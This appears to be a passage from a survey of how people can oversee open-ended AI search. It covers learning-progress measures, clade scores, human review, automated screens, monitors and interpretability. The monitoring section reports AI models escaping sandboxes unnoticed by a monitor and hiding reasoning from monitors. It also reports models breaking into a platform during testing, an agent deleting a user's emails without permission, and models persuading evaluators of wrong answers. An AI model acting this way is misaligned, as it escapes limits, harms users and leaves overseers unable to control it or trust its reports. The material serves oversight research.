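| Test | Success rate | Fast average | Slow average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
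| 1 | 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.650 | 0.475 | 0.175 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.725 | 0.600 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.795 | 0.778 | 0.017 |

The gap grows while the agent improves and then shrinks toward zero, even though the agent still succeeds 80% of the time. A task that the agent always fails also has a gap of zero. Training on the tasks with the largest gaps therefore keeps the agent at the edge of its ability. Newer work uses the same idea but calculates progress differently. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, fits a straight line to a task's recent success rates and uses the line's slope.

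The sign of the gap matters for oversight. If the success rate fell from a steady 80% to 20%, the next gap would be −0.15, a warning that the agent was losing a skill. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses the absolute value so that the agent also practices what it is forgetting. That is sensible for training, but an overseer who saw only the absolute value couldn't tell learning from forgetting.

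The warning also depends on repeating the test. In the 2026 method, a task with no new results keeps its old learning-progress estimate, so the system could lose a skill without the estimate changing. If there are infinitely many possible tasks, nobody can keep retesting every one.

### When the measure becomes the target

An agent can make steady progress on things that don't matter. Zhang and colleagues imagine an agent that endlessly learns slightly different ways to arrange silverware. Each arrangement is new and learnable, so a program that looks for learning progress can keep finding it without moving on to anything else.

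They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The task pool had 15 tasks that they considered interesting, 90 "boring" numerical variants, such as collecting anywhere from two to ten pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. An agent that trained on random tasks learned 4 tasks in the median run, 3 of them interesting. Choosing tasks by learning progress raised this to 55, but only 9 were interesting.

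Learning progress kept the agent away from the impossible tasks, as intended, but was barely better than chance at finding the interesting ones. Interesting tasks made up 14% of the possible tasks (15 of 105) and 16% of those the agent learned (9 of 55). The exact percentages depend on how many boring tasks the researchers included, but a real environment also has plenty of trivial variants, since the number of pieces of wood to collect can always be increased.

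This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. If a teacher has already chosen worthwhile tasks, learning progress is a good sign that a student is benefiting from them. But when learning progress is also used to choose the tasks, any learnable task qualifies, even a worthless one. Novelty scores fail in a similar way. Lehman and Stanley's robots wandered off into empty space because every spot there was new.

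The label "boring" can also be wrong. In Crafter's technology tree, the agent must complete some simple tasks several times before it can attempt harder ones, so practice at collecting more wood could be a useful detour.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to ask a language model what people would find interesting. Another is to build a measure that is harder to satisfy with trivial variants. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) does this for POET, a program that invents obstacle courses and trains simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. The original POET compared courses by hand-picked features, such as the height of the stumps. The enhanced version compares them by how well different walkers do on each course. It tests all past and present walkers, clips extreme scores, converts the scores into ranks between −0.5 and 0.5, and measures the distance between the courses' lists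 of ranks.

Suppose walkers A, B and C finish in that order on flat ground. If they finish in the same order on slightly rougher ground, the distance is zero and the rougher course doesn't count as new. Now add tall stumps. Walker C keeps one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but clears the stumps, so C comes first and A comes last. The distance is then

$$\sqrt{(0.5-(-0.5))^2+(0-0)^2+(-0.5-0.5)^2}\approx 1.41$$

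This would probably also filter out many of the wood-collecting tasks, because agents that are good at collecting four pieces tend to be good at collecting five. When Wang, Lehman and colleagues tried it on the original obstacle courses, it produced courses as diverse and difficult as those produced with the hand-picked features, but used about 82% more computation. It also needs a score for every walker on every course, and a course can change the walkers' ranking for unimportant reasons.

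### Judging by descendants

A stepping stone is valuable for what it leads to, so the natural test is to wait and see what that is. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a program that evolves coding agents, expresses this test as a formula.

The Darwin Gödel Machine favors high-scoring agents as parents, which assumes that agents that code well also produce good descendants. *Darwin Godel Machine* defends this assumption on the grounds that rewriting one's own code is itself a coding task. *Hyperagents* notes that continued improvement depends on the two abilities going together. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), who revised the system in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, measured the connection and found that it was weak.

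Their alternative is to score an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. Write $C(a)$ for the clade of agent $a$, and $n_{\text{pass}}$ and $n_{\text{fail}}$ for the number of benchmark tests that an agent has passed and failed. The clade score is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\sum_{a'\in C(a)} n_{\text{pass}}(a')}{\sum_{a'\in C(a)} \left(n_{\text{pass}}(a')+n_{\text{fail}}(a')\right)}$$

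CMP stands for "clade-metaproductivity", and the hat marks it as an estimate. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its two children pass 5 and 4 of 10. Agent B passes 4 of 10, but its two children each pass 7. A scores higher on its own, but B's clade passes 18 of 30 tests against 15 for A's, so the program would be more likely to breed from B.

To test whether the clade score predicts later results, Wang, Piękos and colleagues looked at finished searches and found the best result each agent's descendants reached. They left the branch with that result out of the clade score, because otherwise the score would have included the result it was supposed to predict. The table gives the correlation between each guide and the best later result, where 1 would be perfect. In the weighted figures, agents with more test results count for more.

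| Guide to choosing parents | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Clade score | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The clade score does better in every column, but the margin depends heavily on the weighting. Its effect on the final agents was modest. On a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34 and the Darwin Gödel Machine's best solved 32. The difference in computation was clearer, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231.

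A new agent has no descendants, so its clade score is just its own score. The only way to find out whether it is a stepping stone is to create and test some children. The program chooses parents partly at random to give lineages with few test results a chance. Its fixed budget also limits how long it can wait for a lineage to improve. In a search without a fixed budget, nobody can say when an unproductive lineage has had enough time.

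The more serious limitation is that the clade score still relies on a benchmark. Somebody has to decide what counts as passing, and the mathematical argument for the method rests on the assumption that only the final agent's test performance matters. If an agent's descendants wrote better code but also deleted their logs, the clade score would still be high. Wang, Piękos and colleagues acknowledge that a self-rewriting agent may change in unexpected ways, and they ran theirs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its changes couldn't affect anything else.

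Without a benchmark, there are no passed tests for the formula to add up. An overseer could count descendants instead, but that would reward whatever reproduces best, including parasites like those in Tierra.

### Measuring whether innovation continues

Researchers in artificial life have long tried to measure innovation without scoring performance on any task. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, proposed looking at what lasts. The observer first decides what to count as a component of the system, such as a genotype or a family of species. Each component gets a counter that goes up by one for every time step the component exists. Three statistics follow from the counters:

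- Diversity is the number of components that exist at a given time.
- Mean activity is the sum of their counters divided by the diversity.
- New activity covers only components that have just lasted long enough to suggest that luck wasn't the reason. It is the sum of their counters, again divided by the diversity.

Bedau and colleagues run a "neutral shadow" next to the real system to find out how long a component must last before its survival suggests selection. The shadow copies the timing of every birth and death but picks the individuals at random. If components in the real system outlast those in the shadow, selection is probably responsible.

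They then sort systems into three classes. The first has no adaptive activity, and the second has a bounded amount. In the third, diversity keeps growing while new activity stays above zero. The fossil record belongs to the third class. Echo, an artificial world whose creatures fight, trade and mate, did not show this unbounded growth.

It is easy to build a trivial model that passes these statistical tests for open-ended evolution. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley filled a grid with "hosts", each a fixed string of 32 ones and zeros, and let "parasites", which were also strings, spread across it. The better a parasite matched its host, the fitter it was. Diversity kept growing and new activity stayed positive, at least until Maley stopped the run with the grid half full. New activity was still lower than in the shadow during the run, but it was rising while the shadow's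 was falling. These statistics put the model in the same class as life on Earth, although it produced only strings of 32 digits. Maley called this success "underwhelming" and concluded that open-ended evolution must involve more than the statistics capture.

The same thing has happened with other criteria. In *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, Taylor (2020) discusses a simple program by Hintze that supposedly meets every proposed requirement for open-ended evolution. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) still finds no full consensus on how to define the term.

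*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) considers Bedau and colleagues' classification the best test available, but its main criticism is that the statistics don't show whether new components build on earlier ones. An overseer needs to know this because a productive detour has to lead to something, whereas a system that keeps producing unrelated novelties is closer to drifting.

An overseer would also have to choose carefully what to count. Bedau and colleagues point out that one system can fall into different classes at different levels. A program that writes research proposals might never run out of new proposals but run out of new topics in a week. Something can also last a long time without being valuable. The island agent's false note about throwing blocks, for example, lasted to the end of the run.

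Enhanced POET uses a measure that is harder to inflate with trivial novelty. It counts the new obstacle courses that the system has both created and solved. A course counts only if it is neither too easy nor too hard when tested against every walker the run has produced so far, and if some walker eventually crosses it. The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds because it could build only a few kinds of obstacle. The enhanced version could draw almost any landscape and was still adding courses at the end of 60,000 rounds.

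Its count grew a little more slowly after 30,000 rounds. Wang, Lehman and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses that take longer to learn, rather than to a shortage of new ones. An overseer who saw only the curve couldn't tell which explanation was right.

They also address the worry that a system like POET might just be wandering. They point out that the walkers learned recognizable skills, such as bracing for a landing after a fall. Better evidence comes from an experiment that tested whether the detours were necessary. They picked 15 courses from the early, middle and late parts of five runs, and tried to train walkers on each course directly, with as much computation as POET had used to solve it. They also tried starting from flat ground and gradually reshaping it into the course. Both methods could solve early courses, but they did significantly worse than POET on the middle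 and late ones. POET's walkers, which had trained on other courses first, could cross landscapes that the other methods mostly couldn't handle.

This is about the clearest way to show that a detour was productive, and an overseer could try it on other systems. But it only works afterwards, when there is a result to aim for and a way to check whether the direct route reaches it. It also can't show that the result was worth having. A system that invented new computer security systems and learned to break into them could have a rising count and pass the same experiment.

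### Running the same history again

All these signals come from watching a single run, in which a strange turn could be accidental or inevitable. To tell which, Ecoffet and colleagues propose running the search for a while, saving its state, and starting several copies from that state with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's chance events. An overseer can then measure how far the copies diverge. The idea comes from biology, where Stephen Jay Gould asked whether evolution would produce anything like human intelligence if it ran again.

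If a system that designs molecules begins to concentrate on nerve agents, the overseer can restore the system's state from a week earlier and run ten copies from there. If nine end up with nerve agents again, the cause was probably already present in the saved state or in the rules of the search, and restarting from that point won't help. If only one does, chance played a large part. By repeating this from earlier and later states, the overseer can narrow down when the outcome became likely.

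Forking could also help when a system does something odd but harmless. If it has spent a week on some obscure kind of puzzle, the overseer can let a few copies continue and see whether any of them produce something worthwhile, without committing the main run to the puzzle. This still judges a detour by its descendants, only faster, and somebody still has to recognize a good result.

Rare outcomes can easily fail to appear in a handful of copies. If ten copies all turn out harmless, the chance of a harmful outcome could still be as high as 26%, by the usual 95% standard ($0.74^{10}\approx 0.05$). A hundred harmless copies would lower that limit to about 3%. A 3% risk might be acceptable for a mistake that people can correct, but not for a new virus.

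To measure how far copies diverge, an overseer also has to define distance, which again means deciding which differences matter. And an overseer can fork a run only if everything that influences it can be saved. That is possible for simulated obstacle courses, but not for a system that has been talking to people or buying things online. Ecoffet and colleagues made this proposal in 2020, and earlier studies of chance in digital evolution had not looked at safety. Similar results across the copies would make a system more predictable, but all ten could still do something terrible.

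### Checking a prohibition without a goal

Here is how the signals bear on the three questions that a fixed objective would have answered together:

| Signal | Is it still producing anything new? | Is it worth having? | Is it safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction errors | Yes, for a particular observer and over a limited time | No | No |
| Learning progress | Only on tasks with a success test | No | No, though a negative value reveals a lost skill |
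| Clade score | No | Only as far as the benchmark captures it | No |
| Evolutionary activity | Yes, for whatever the observer counts | No, it shows only what lasts | No |
| Count of new solved courses | Yes, if someone can define "solved" | No | No |
| Forked runs | Only by comparison with the other copies | No | Shows how often a harm recurs, if someone can recognize it |

Novelty is the easiest of the three signals to measure. Only the clade score relates to value, and it does so through a benchmark that people wrote. None of the three can establish that a system is safe.

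Safety doesn't always require a goal, though. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a simple benchmark for novelty search in which the system must find as many new robot behaviors as possible without ever trying one that makes the robot hit a wall. The overseer only has to recognize a collision, which is as easy on the millionth behavior as on the first. Nobody has to know which behaviors will turn out to be valuable or rank them.

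To enforce a prohibition, the overseer only has to answer one yes-or-no question about each artifact. A goal requires more, because the overseer has to be able to compare all the outcomes the system might reach, including those nobody has imagined. The Darwin Gödel Machine already uses a yes-or-no test alongside its benchmark scores. New agents enter its archive only if they compile and can still edit code, whatever their benchmark scores. That rule is meant to keep the search going, but a safety rule could work the same way.

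Checking whether a system has broken a prohibition is easier than preventing it from doing so. A robot that has hit a wall may already be damaged, so Ecoffet and colleagues want the search to avoid such behaviors before trying them, by predicting collisions from earlier experience. They ask how often this is possible and what it would take to reach a given level of confidence. These predictions are likely to be least reliable for the most novel behaviors, which are the ones the search is meant to find.

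A prohibition covers only what somebody thought to forbid. A robot forbidden to hit walls could still fall down the stairs. A broader rule, such as "don't damage the robot", would cover the stairs, but it is harder to check because some damage shows up only later. "Don't harm anyone" is broader still, and checking it takes much of the judgment that a full objective would need. Prohibitions therefore work best for harms that people can describe precisely and detect quickly. Overseers also can't use them to tell a productive detour from drift, since a robot can obey the rule against hitting walls by never moving.

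## What can human reviewers do, and where do they run out?

A program can enforce a rule against hitting walls, but judging whether an odd new behavior is worth pursuing takes a person or a stand-in for one. Ecoffet and colleagues list four jobs people could do in an open-ended search: choosing which artifacts reproduce, changing the incentives during a run, stopping an agent before it causes harm, and breeding the finished products further.

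Choosing which candidates reproduce gives people the most direct control, but they have to keep choosing for as long as the search runs. Changing an incentive takes one decision, although its effects are hard to foresee. For example, if a system that invents board games keeps making them longer, an overseer could start rewarding short games and get games that the first player wins in one move.

A person can stop an agent only if they notice the problem in time and have a switch that works. Sheth and colleagues describe a case in which OpenClaw, an autonomous AI assistant, had access to a user's email and an instruction to ask before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software condensed the contents and lost that instruction. The agent then began deleting emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely.

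Breeding finished products is less urgent because the search is already over. People did something like this when they bred wolves into dogs. It suits products that are safe to keep while someone reshapes them, such as a clumsy walking robot, but not dangerous ones, such as a new virus.

Human review takes time, and Ecoffet and colleagues warn that interactive search could take too much of it to be practical at scale. They want researchers to find out which kinds of human input have the most effect for the time they take.

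### Evolution by taste

In interactive evolution, people choose the candidates they like, and the program mixes and mutates those to fill the next screen. Picbreeder, for example, let users breed pictures by taste. Nobody has to write down what makes a candidate good, and people can change their minds when something unexpected turns up.

People also get tired, and a typical session lasts only 10 to 20 generations, according to earlier research cited in *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration* (Woolley and Stanley, 2014). At that rate, the Picbreeder skull, which took 74 generations, would have needed four to eight sessions, and a picture of a car, which took 106, would have needed six to eleven. Picbreeder made these longer searches possible by letting users continue from each other's pictures.

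A crowd is still slow compared with a computer. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that more than 1,000 users made almost 10,000 pictures over seven years, or about four a day.

### Letting the computer explore between choices

Woolley and Stanley tried to get more out of each human choice. They used the two mazes from Lehman and Stanley's work on novelty search, whose dead ends lead close to the goal. Users saw twelve simulated robots at a time, each drawn as a trail through the maze. They selected the promising ones and then pressed one of three buttons:

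- "Step" bred a single new generation, as in ordinary interactive evolution.
- "Novelty" ran a novelty search in the background, starting from the selected robots, and came back with a screen of behaviors that were new to the session.
- "Optimize" ran a directed search for robots that ended up closer to the goal.

Six people who knew the field, but weren't the paper's authors, each solved both mazes five times. Woolley and Stanley compared them with five other people who had no Novelty button and with three automatic methods. One automatic method was a directed search with waypoints along the correct route, so that dead ends no longer misled it. Every method had 30 runs on each maze. The table shows the average number of robots the computer tested before one reached the goal.

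| Method | Easier maze | Harder maze |
|---|---|---|
| People with the Novelty button | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| People without it | 12,741 | 24,447 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Directed search with waypoints | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Directed search toward the goal | 55,066 | Only 4 of 30 runs succeeded |

Being able to see the whole maze doesn't by itself explain why people with the Novelty button needed so few tests. A program given the correct route as waypoints still needed more than three times as many. People without the button could also see the maze, but on the harder one they made an average of about 1,180 choices per solution, compared with 32 for people who had it.

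The robots' end points show what people contributed. Few robots ended up in the dead ends, and many clustered at corners, where users were looking for one that could make the turn. Users could also reject a robot that made pointless loops, even if it ended up in a good place. Woolley and Stanley think writing such judgments into a score would have taken longer than making them by eye.

The task suited human judges unusually well, though, because they could take in a trail at a glance and all knew where the exit was. Woolley and Stanley expect people to have similar insight in other tasks. With a two-legged robot, for instance, a person can see that a rhythmic leg movement is promising even if the robot falls over. They accept that only further experiments can settle this.

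Reviewing only a small share of what a search produces can also be a safety problem. On the harder maze, 32 choices from screens of twelve cover fewer than 400 of the roughly 7,500 robots the computer tested, so nobody looked at the other 95%. This was harmless because the robots were simulated, but it would be a bad way to supervise artifacts that can do damage as soon as somebody runs them. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest studying whether this kind of human input also makes a search safer. The 2014 experiment only measured whether it made the search more efficient.

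### Teaching a program what counts as different

People can also teach a program how they judge whether artifacts are different, and the program can then apply that judgment to artifacts they never see. This is useful for quality diversity, a family of methods that look for many good solutions of different kinds. Rainbow Teaming is one of these methods, and somebody normally has to choose the axes of a grid like its grid of risk categories and attack styles. For robots in a maze, the axes can be the robot's position, but it is much less clear which axes to use for pictures of bears.

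Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn the axes from comparisons. A person looks at three artifacts and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. The program represents each artifact by a short list of numbers, $z$, and adjusts how it calculates them until the distances between artifacts agree with the person's answers. If the person says that the second artifact is more like the first, the program tries to reduce this loss:

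$$\mathcal{L}=\max\bigl(0,\; m+D(z_1,z_2)-D(z_1,z_3)\bigr)$$

Here $D$ is the distance between two artifacts and $m$ is a safety margin. Suppose the margin is 1, and the program places the second artifact 3 units from the first and the third 2 units from the first. The loss is $1+3-2=2$. It reaches zero once the third artifact is at least one unit farther from the first than the second is. After many comparisons, the numbers in $z$ can serve as the axes of the archive.

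The comparisons have to continue during the search. Early artifacts are random and mostly poor, and the differences that stand out among them may not matter later. Ding and colleagues therefore draw new comparisons from the archive as it fills up. They tested this on a simulated robot arm and a maze, using a score from 0 to 100 that rewards both the variety and the quality of the solutions:

| Source of the axes | Arm: everything found | Arm: final archive | Maze: everything found | Maze: final archive |
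|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons at the start only | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| Comparisons throughout | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| The correct axes | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

With the learned axes, the search found nearly as good a range of solutions as it did with the correct axes. But the learned axes were much worse for choosing which solutions to keep, especially in the maze, so a reviewer who looked only at the final archive would miss much of what the search had found.

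No people took part in these two tests. A program computed the "human" answers from the true positions of the arm and the robot, so the answers were never careless or inconsistent. Another test used pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and took its comparisons from a model trained on real human judgments. In a blind study with 50 people, 58% preferred the resulting pictures and 32% preferred an ordinary selection, while 67% found the new pictures more diverse. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) presents a similar method that also produced more variety by people's own standards.

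A few human judgments can guide a long search this way. Ding and colleagues could estimate whether they had enough judgments by checking how well the program predicted answers it hadn't trained on. But their method also needs a separate score for quality, which in the picture test measured how well each picture matched its prompt. The learned distance can't replace that score, because it only measures how similar two things are. If a chemist correctly says that two poisons are more like each other than like a painkiller, the program will keep some poisons as well as some painkillers.

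### When the reviewer can't follow

People also need to understand what they are comparing. Hughes and colleagues argue that people can guide an open-ended system only if they at least partly understand why its new artifacts matter.

Suppose a system offers a reviewer pairs of chip designs, and some designs have a flaw that the reviewer can't recognize. The reviewer's choices will be random with respect to the flaw, so even a hundred generations of them would put no pressure on the system to remove it. If the flawed designs also happen to look neater, the reviewer will end up selecting for the flaw, much as the token market in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment selected for wrong answers by rewarding short ones. Sheth and colleagues point to a worse possibility, that language models can learn to give wrong answers that persuade the people evaluating them.

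Hughes and colleagues would like open-ended systems to help people keep up, for example by aiming to teach their observers. They say human technology has stayed learnable because people compress knowledge into a form that fits in their collective memory. For instance, a student can learn calculus from a textbook instead of reading every paper in its history. An open-ended system could perhaps write textbooks about its own discoveries, but its overseers would then depend on those textbooks being accurate.

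Even a reviewer who could understand any artifact couldn't look at all of them. Hughes and colleagues therefore say that a complete solution must also bring unexpected and possibly important artifacts to people's attention. This is hard to do. A filter trained on what reviewers flagged in the past will be best at finding similar artifacts, not unexpected ones. If the system itself selects what to show, the overseers have to rely on it for everything they know about its output.

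### One reviewer and 10,000 artifacts

Much depends on the filter. Suppose a system produces 10,000 artifacts a day, about as many as Picbreeder's users made in seven years. Suppose also that ten of each day's artifacts are harmful, and that one reviewer can read 100 a day and never makes a mistake.

If the reviewer reads a random 100 artifacts a day, or 1% of the total, they find an average of 0.1 harmful ones a day, which is one every ten days. They miss the other 9.9 a day.

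Now add an automatic screen that catches 95% of harmful artifacts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. It sends the reviewer

$$0.95\times 10+0.02\times 9{,}990=9.5+199.8\approx 209$$

artifacts a day. Most of the pile consists of false alarms, because harmless artifacts are so much more common. It is also twice what one person can read. A reviewer who reads a random 100 of the 209 will find about 4.5 harmful artifacts, which is 45 times better than having no screen. Two or three reviewers could find all 9.5.

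Then suppose the system moves into unfamiliar territory and the screen's catch rate falls to 50%:

| | Artifacts sent to review | Harmful ones among them | Harmful ones that one reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Screen that catches 95% | 209 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| Screen that catches 50% | 205 | 5.0 | 2.4 |

Five harmful artifacts a day now bypass the reviewers, and hiring more people to read the flagged pile won't catch them. The failure is also hard to notice. The pile has barely shrunk, from 209 artifacts to 205, and although the reviewer finds fewer harmful ones, that would also happen if the system had become safer. If the system produced only five harmful artifacts a day and the original screen were still in place, one reviewer would find about 2.3 of them, close to the 2.4 found now.

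Reviewers could eventually learn how well the screen works by reading some of the artifacts it let through, but this would be slow. With five harmful artifacts among about 9,800, a reviewer who read 100 a day would come across one about every 20 days. Overseers could also plant harmful artifacts and count how many the screen catches, which is much faster but only tests for kinds of harm that somebody has already thought of.

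Sheth and colleagues recommend several layers of review, in which cheap monitors check everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable, more expensive supervisors. Suppose a slower checker rereads the 209 flagged artifacts, catches 90% of the harmful ones and clears 80% of the false alarms. That leaves about 49 artifacts, including 8.6 harmful ones, and a single reviewer can read them all with time to spare. Later layers can't recover what the first one lets through, so if the first layer catches only half of the harmful artifacts, the reviewer will find at most five a day.

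Sheth and colleagues also want the monitors to keep learning as the system changes. The screen might then recover its catch rate, if people found and labeled enough of the new harmful artifacts to train it on. They suggest limiting how complex artifacts can become, so that reviewers can keep up.

The calculation doesn't account for the harm that artifacts can do before anyone has read them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while safety testing was still under way. Axios also found that the pace of AI development and the rising cost of computation were straining the people who test frontier models, just as those models' abilities were becoming harder to measure.

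### Monitors with less to read

Developers already use monitors, typically other AI models, to oversee AI agents. A monitor reads an agent's actions and the reasoning the agent writes down while planning them. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, describes how a monitor can trigger automatic safeguards or call in a human reviewer.

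Several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might change. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), found that some of the properties were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

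A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), describes a test of how much mathematics a model can work out without writing anything down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Sheth and colleagues propose making open-ended systems produce readable reasoning that people can audit, but such an audit can show less when a model needs to write down less of its reasoning.

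Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when testers told them to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't show how often models leave content out without being told.

In another experiment, the testers had models try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

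These percentages can't simply replace the 95% or 50% in the calculation above, because the attempts that didn't end in an unnoticed escape include some that failed as well as some that were caught. The monitor's task was harder than it would be in normal use, since the sandbox was weak and the monitor couldn't see any reasoning. It was also easier in one way, because everyone knew what an escape was, whereas the monitor of an open-ended system may have to recognize a kind of harm that nobody has described. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

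### Looking inside the system

If reviewers learn less from a system's output than they used to, they could try to examine its internal workings. Ecoffet and colleagues hoped in 2020 that this kind of study, called interpretability, could be automated. Existing methods often needed manual analysis and suited only particular designs, but an open-ended search might invent new kinds of neural network. Neuroscientists still haven't reverse-engineered the brain, and even a moderately complex new artificial design might also take enormous effort to understand. Hughes and colleagues also see promise in automated interpretability, but note that the explanations would have to become more complex along with the system, so the tool would need to be able to explain anything.

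Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, and now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). The team has found it difficult to give a full account of a model's mechanisms, but is making better progress on translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be the main line of defense. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

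Lindsey gives the trend that AISI measured as one reason for the change. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As written reasoning becomes less informative, monitors that inspect internal activity become more valuable.

This is discouraging for the full version of the 2020 hope. Even Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which study their own models with complete access to the internals, have turned away from complete explanations. Reviewers can hardly count on a complete explanation of a design that a search invented overnight. The outlook is better for open-ended systems that run on ordinary language models, as many now do, because the newer monitors could alert reviewers that an agent is hiding something.

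Tools for looking inside a model would be less helpful in judging the artifacts it produces. If the model has wrongly concluded that its new molecule is harmless, the tools will show that same wrong conclusion, and a chemist will still have to test the molecule.

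## Can a language model judge what people would find interesting?

Language models can review far more of an open-ended system's output than human reviewers, who can look at only a small share. They have also learned from a huge amount of text in which people describe what fascinates or bores them. Some researchers therefore use them as models of interestingness, prompting them to judge what people would find new and worth pursuing.

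Zhang and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023 with OMNI, their remedy for agents that waste their training on trivial variations.

### How OMNI chooses tasks

OMNI repeats four steps throughout training:

1. It tests the agent on every task and gives each task a sampling weight based on learning progress.
2. It puts the task with the highest success rate on an "interesting" list. A language model then reads that list as the things the agent can already do, and labels any remaining tasks that are boring by comparison. The program adds the most successful task that is still unlabeled to the interesting list and asks again, until every task has a label.
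3. It multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001.
4. It turns the weights into probabilities, and the agent trains on tasks drawn at random with those probabilities.

Take the 15 interesting and 90 boring tasks in Crafter, and suppose they all showed the same learning progress. Without the labels, the agent would spend 14% of its training on interesting tasks. With them, it would spend

$$\frac{15}{15+90\times 0.001}\approx 99.4\%$$

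Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in Crafter, in a grid world called BabyAI with 1,364 possible tasks, and in a simulated kitchen where the language model also proposed the tasks. The table gives the median number of tasks learned across ten runs.

| How the program chose tasks | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks | BabyAI | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
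| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

OMNI's agent learned nearly all the interesting tasks in Crafter. It also learned more of the boring ones, even though it hardly ever practiced them, presumably because skills learned on interesting tasks, such as finding wood, also work for boring ones, such as finding wood twice. As a result, the share of learned tasks that were interesting rose only from 16% to 17%. In the kitchen, the other two methods drew on randomly generated tasks that were mostly too hard, so that result is better evidence of how well the model judges what is feasible than of how well it judges what is interesting.

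These experiments used GPT-3 and GPT-4 and are now mainly of historical interest. They also tested less than the name "model of human notions of interestingness" suggests. Zhang and colleagues made the boring tasks themselves. In the main experiment, they did this by putting numbers into the interesting tasks. In each of the three worked examples in GPT-3's prompt, doing a larger or smaller amount of something the agent could already do counted as boring, so the model mostly had to apply that rule.

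The researchers also compared OMNI with an "oracle", a hand-written rule that gave the 15 chosen tasks full weight and all the others 0.001. OMNI did about as well as the oracle, with a significant difference in only one of the comparisons. So the model's labels were about as useful as the researchers' own, but no independent group of people rated the tasks here either.

In a more revealing variation, Zhang and colleagues added synonymous tasks such as "gather wood", which had the same success test as "collect wood". GPT-3 labeled them boring, as most people would. But the agent couldn't read, so it had to learn each new phrase separately, as an unfamiliar code. OMNI's agent learned 307 tasks, hardly more than the 302 learned using learning progress alone, while the oracle's agent learned 389. OMNI's figure rose to 393 after the researchers explained in the prompt that the agent couldn't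 understand the phrases, because what is worth learning depends on the learner. The researchers discovered GPT-3's mistake by comparing its judgments with an oracle, which an open-ended system usually lacks.

### When models write the tasks too

In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) had language models invent tasks for a small robot that can drive, turn and jump in a physics simulator. The program picks a random task from its archive and retrieves similar ones, including some that the robot failed to learn. A language model reads these and describes a new task that should be learnable and interesting. A model then turns the description into code for the simulated world, the reward that guides training, and a separate test of success.

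Before any training starts, another model compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive, and the program discards the task if this model judges it uninteresting. This second check helps because the model that wrote the task saw only a few earlier ones and may have reinvented an existing task. Faldor and colleagues also cite work on quality diversity through AI feedback, in which a language model takes over the rating, to support the claim that judging a solution is often easier for a model than producing a good one.

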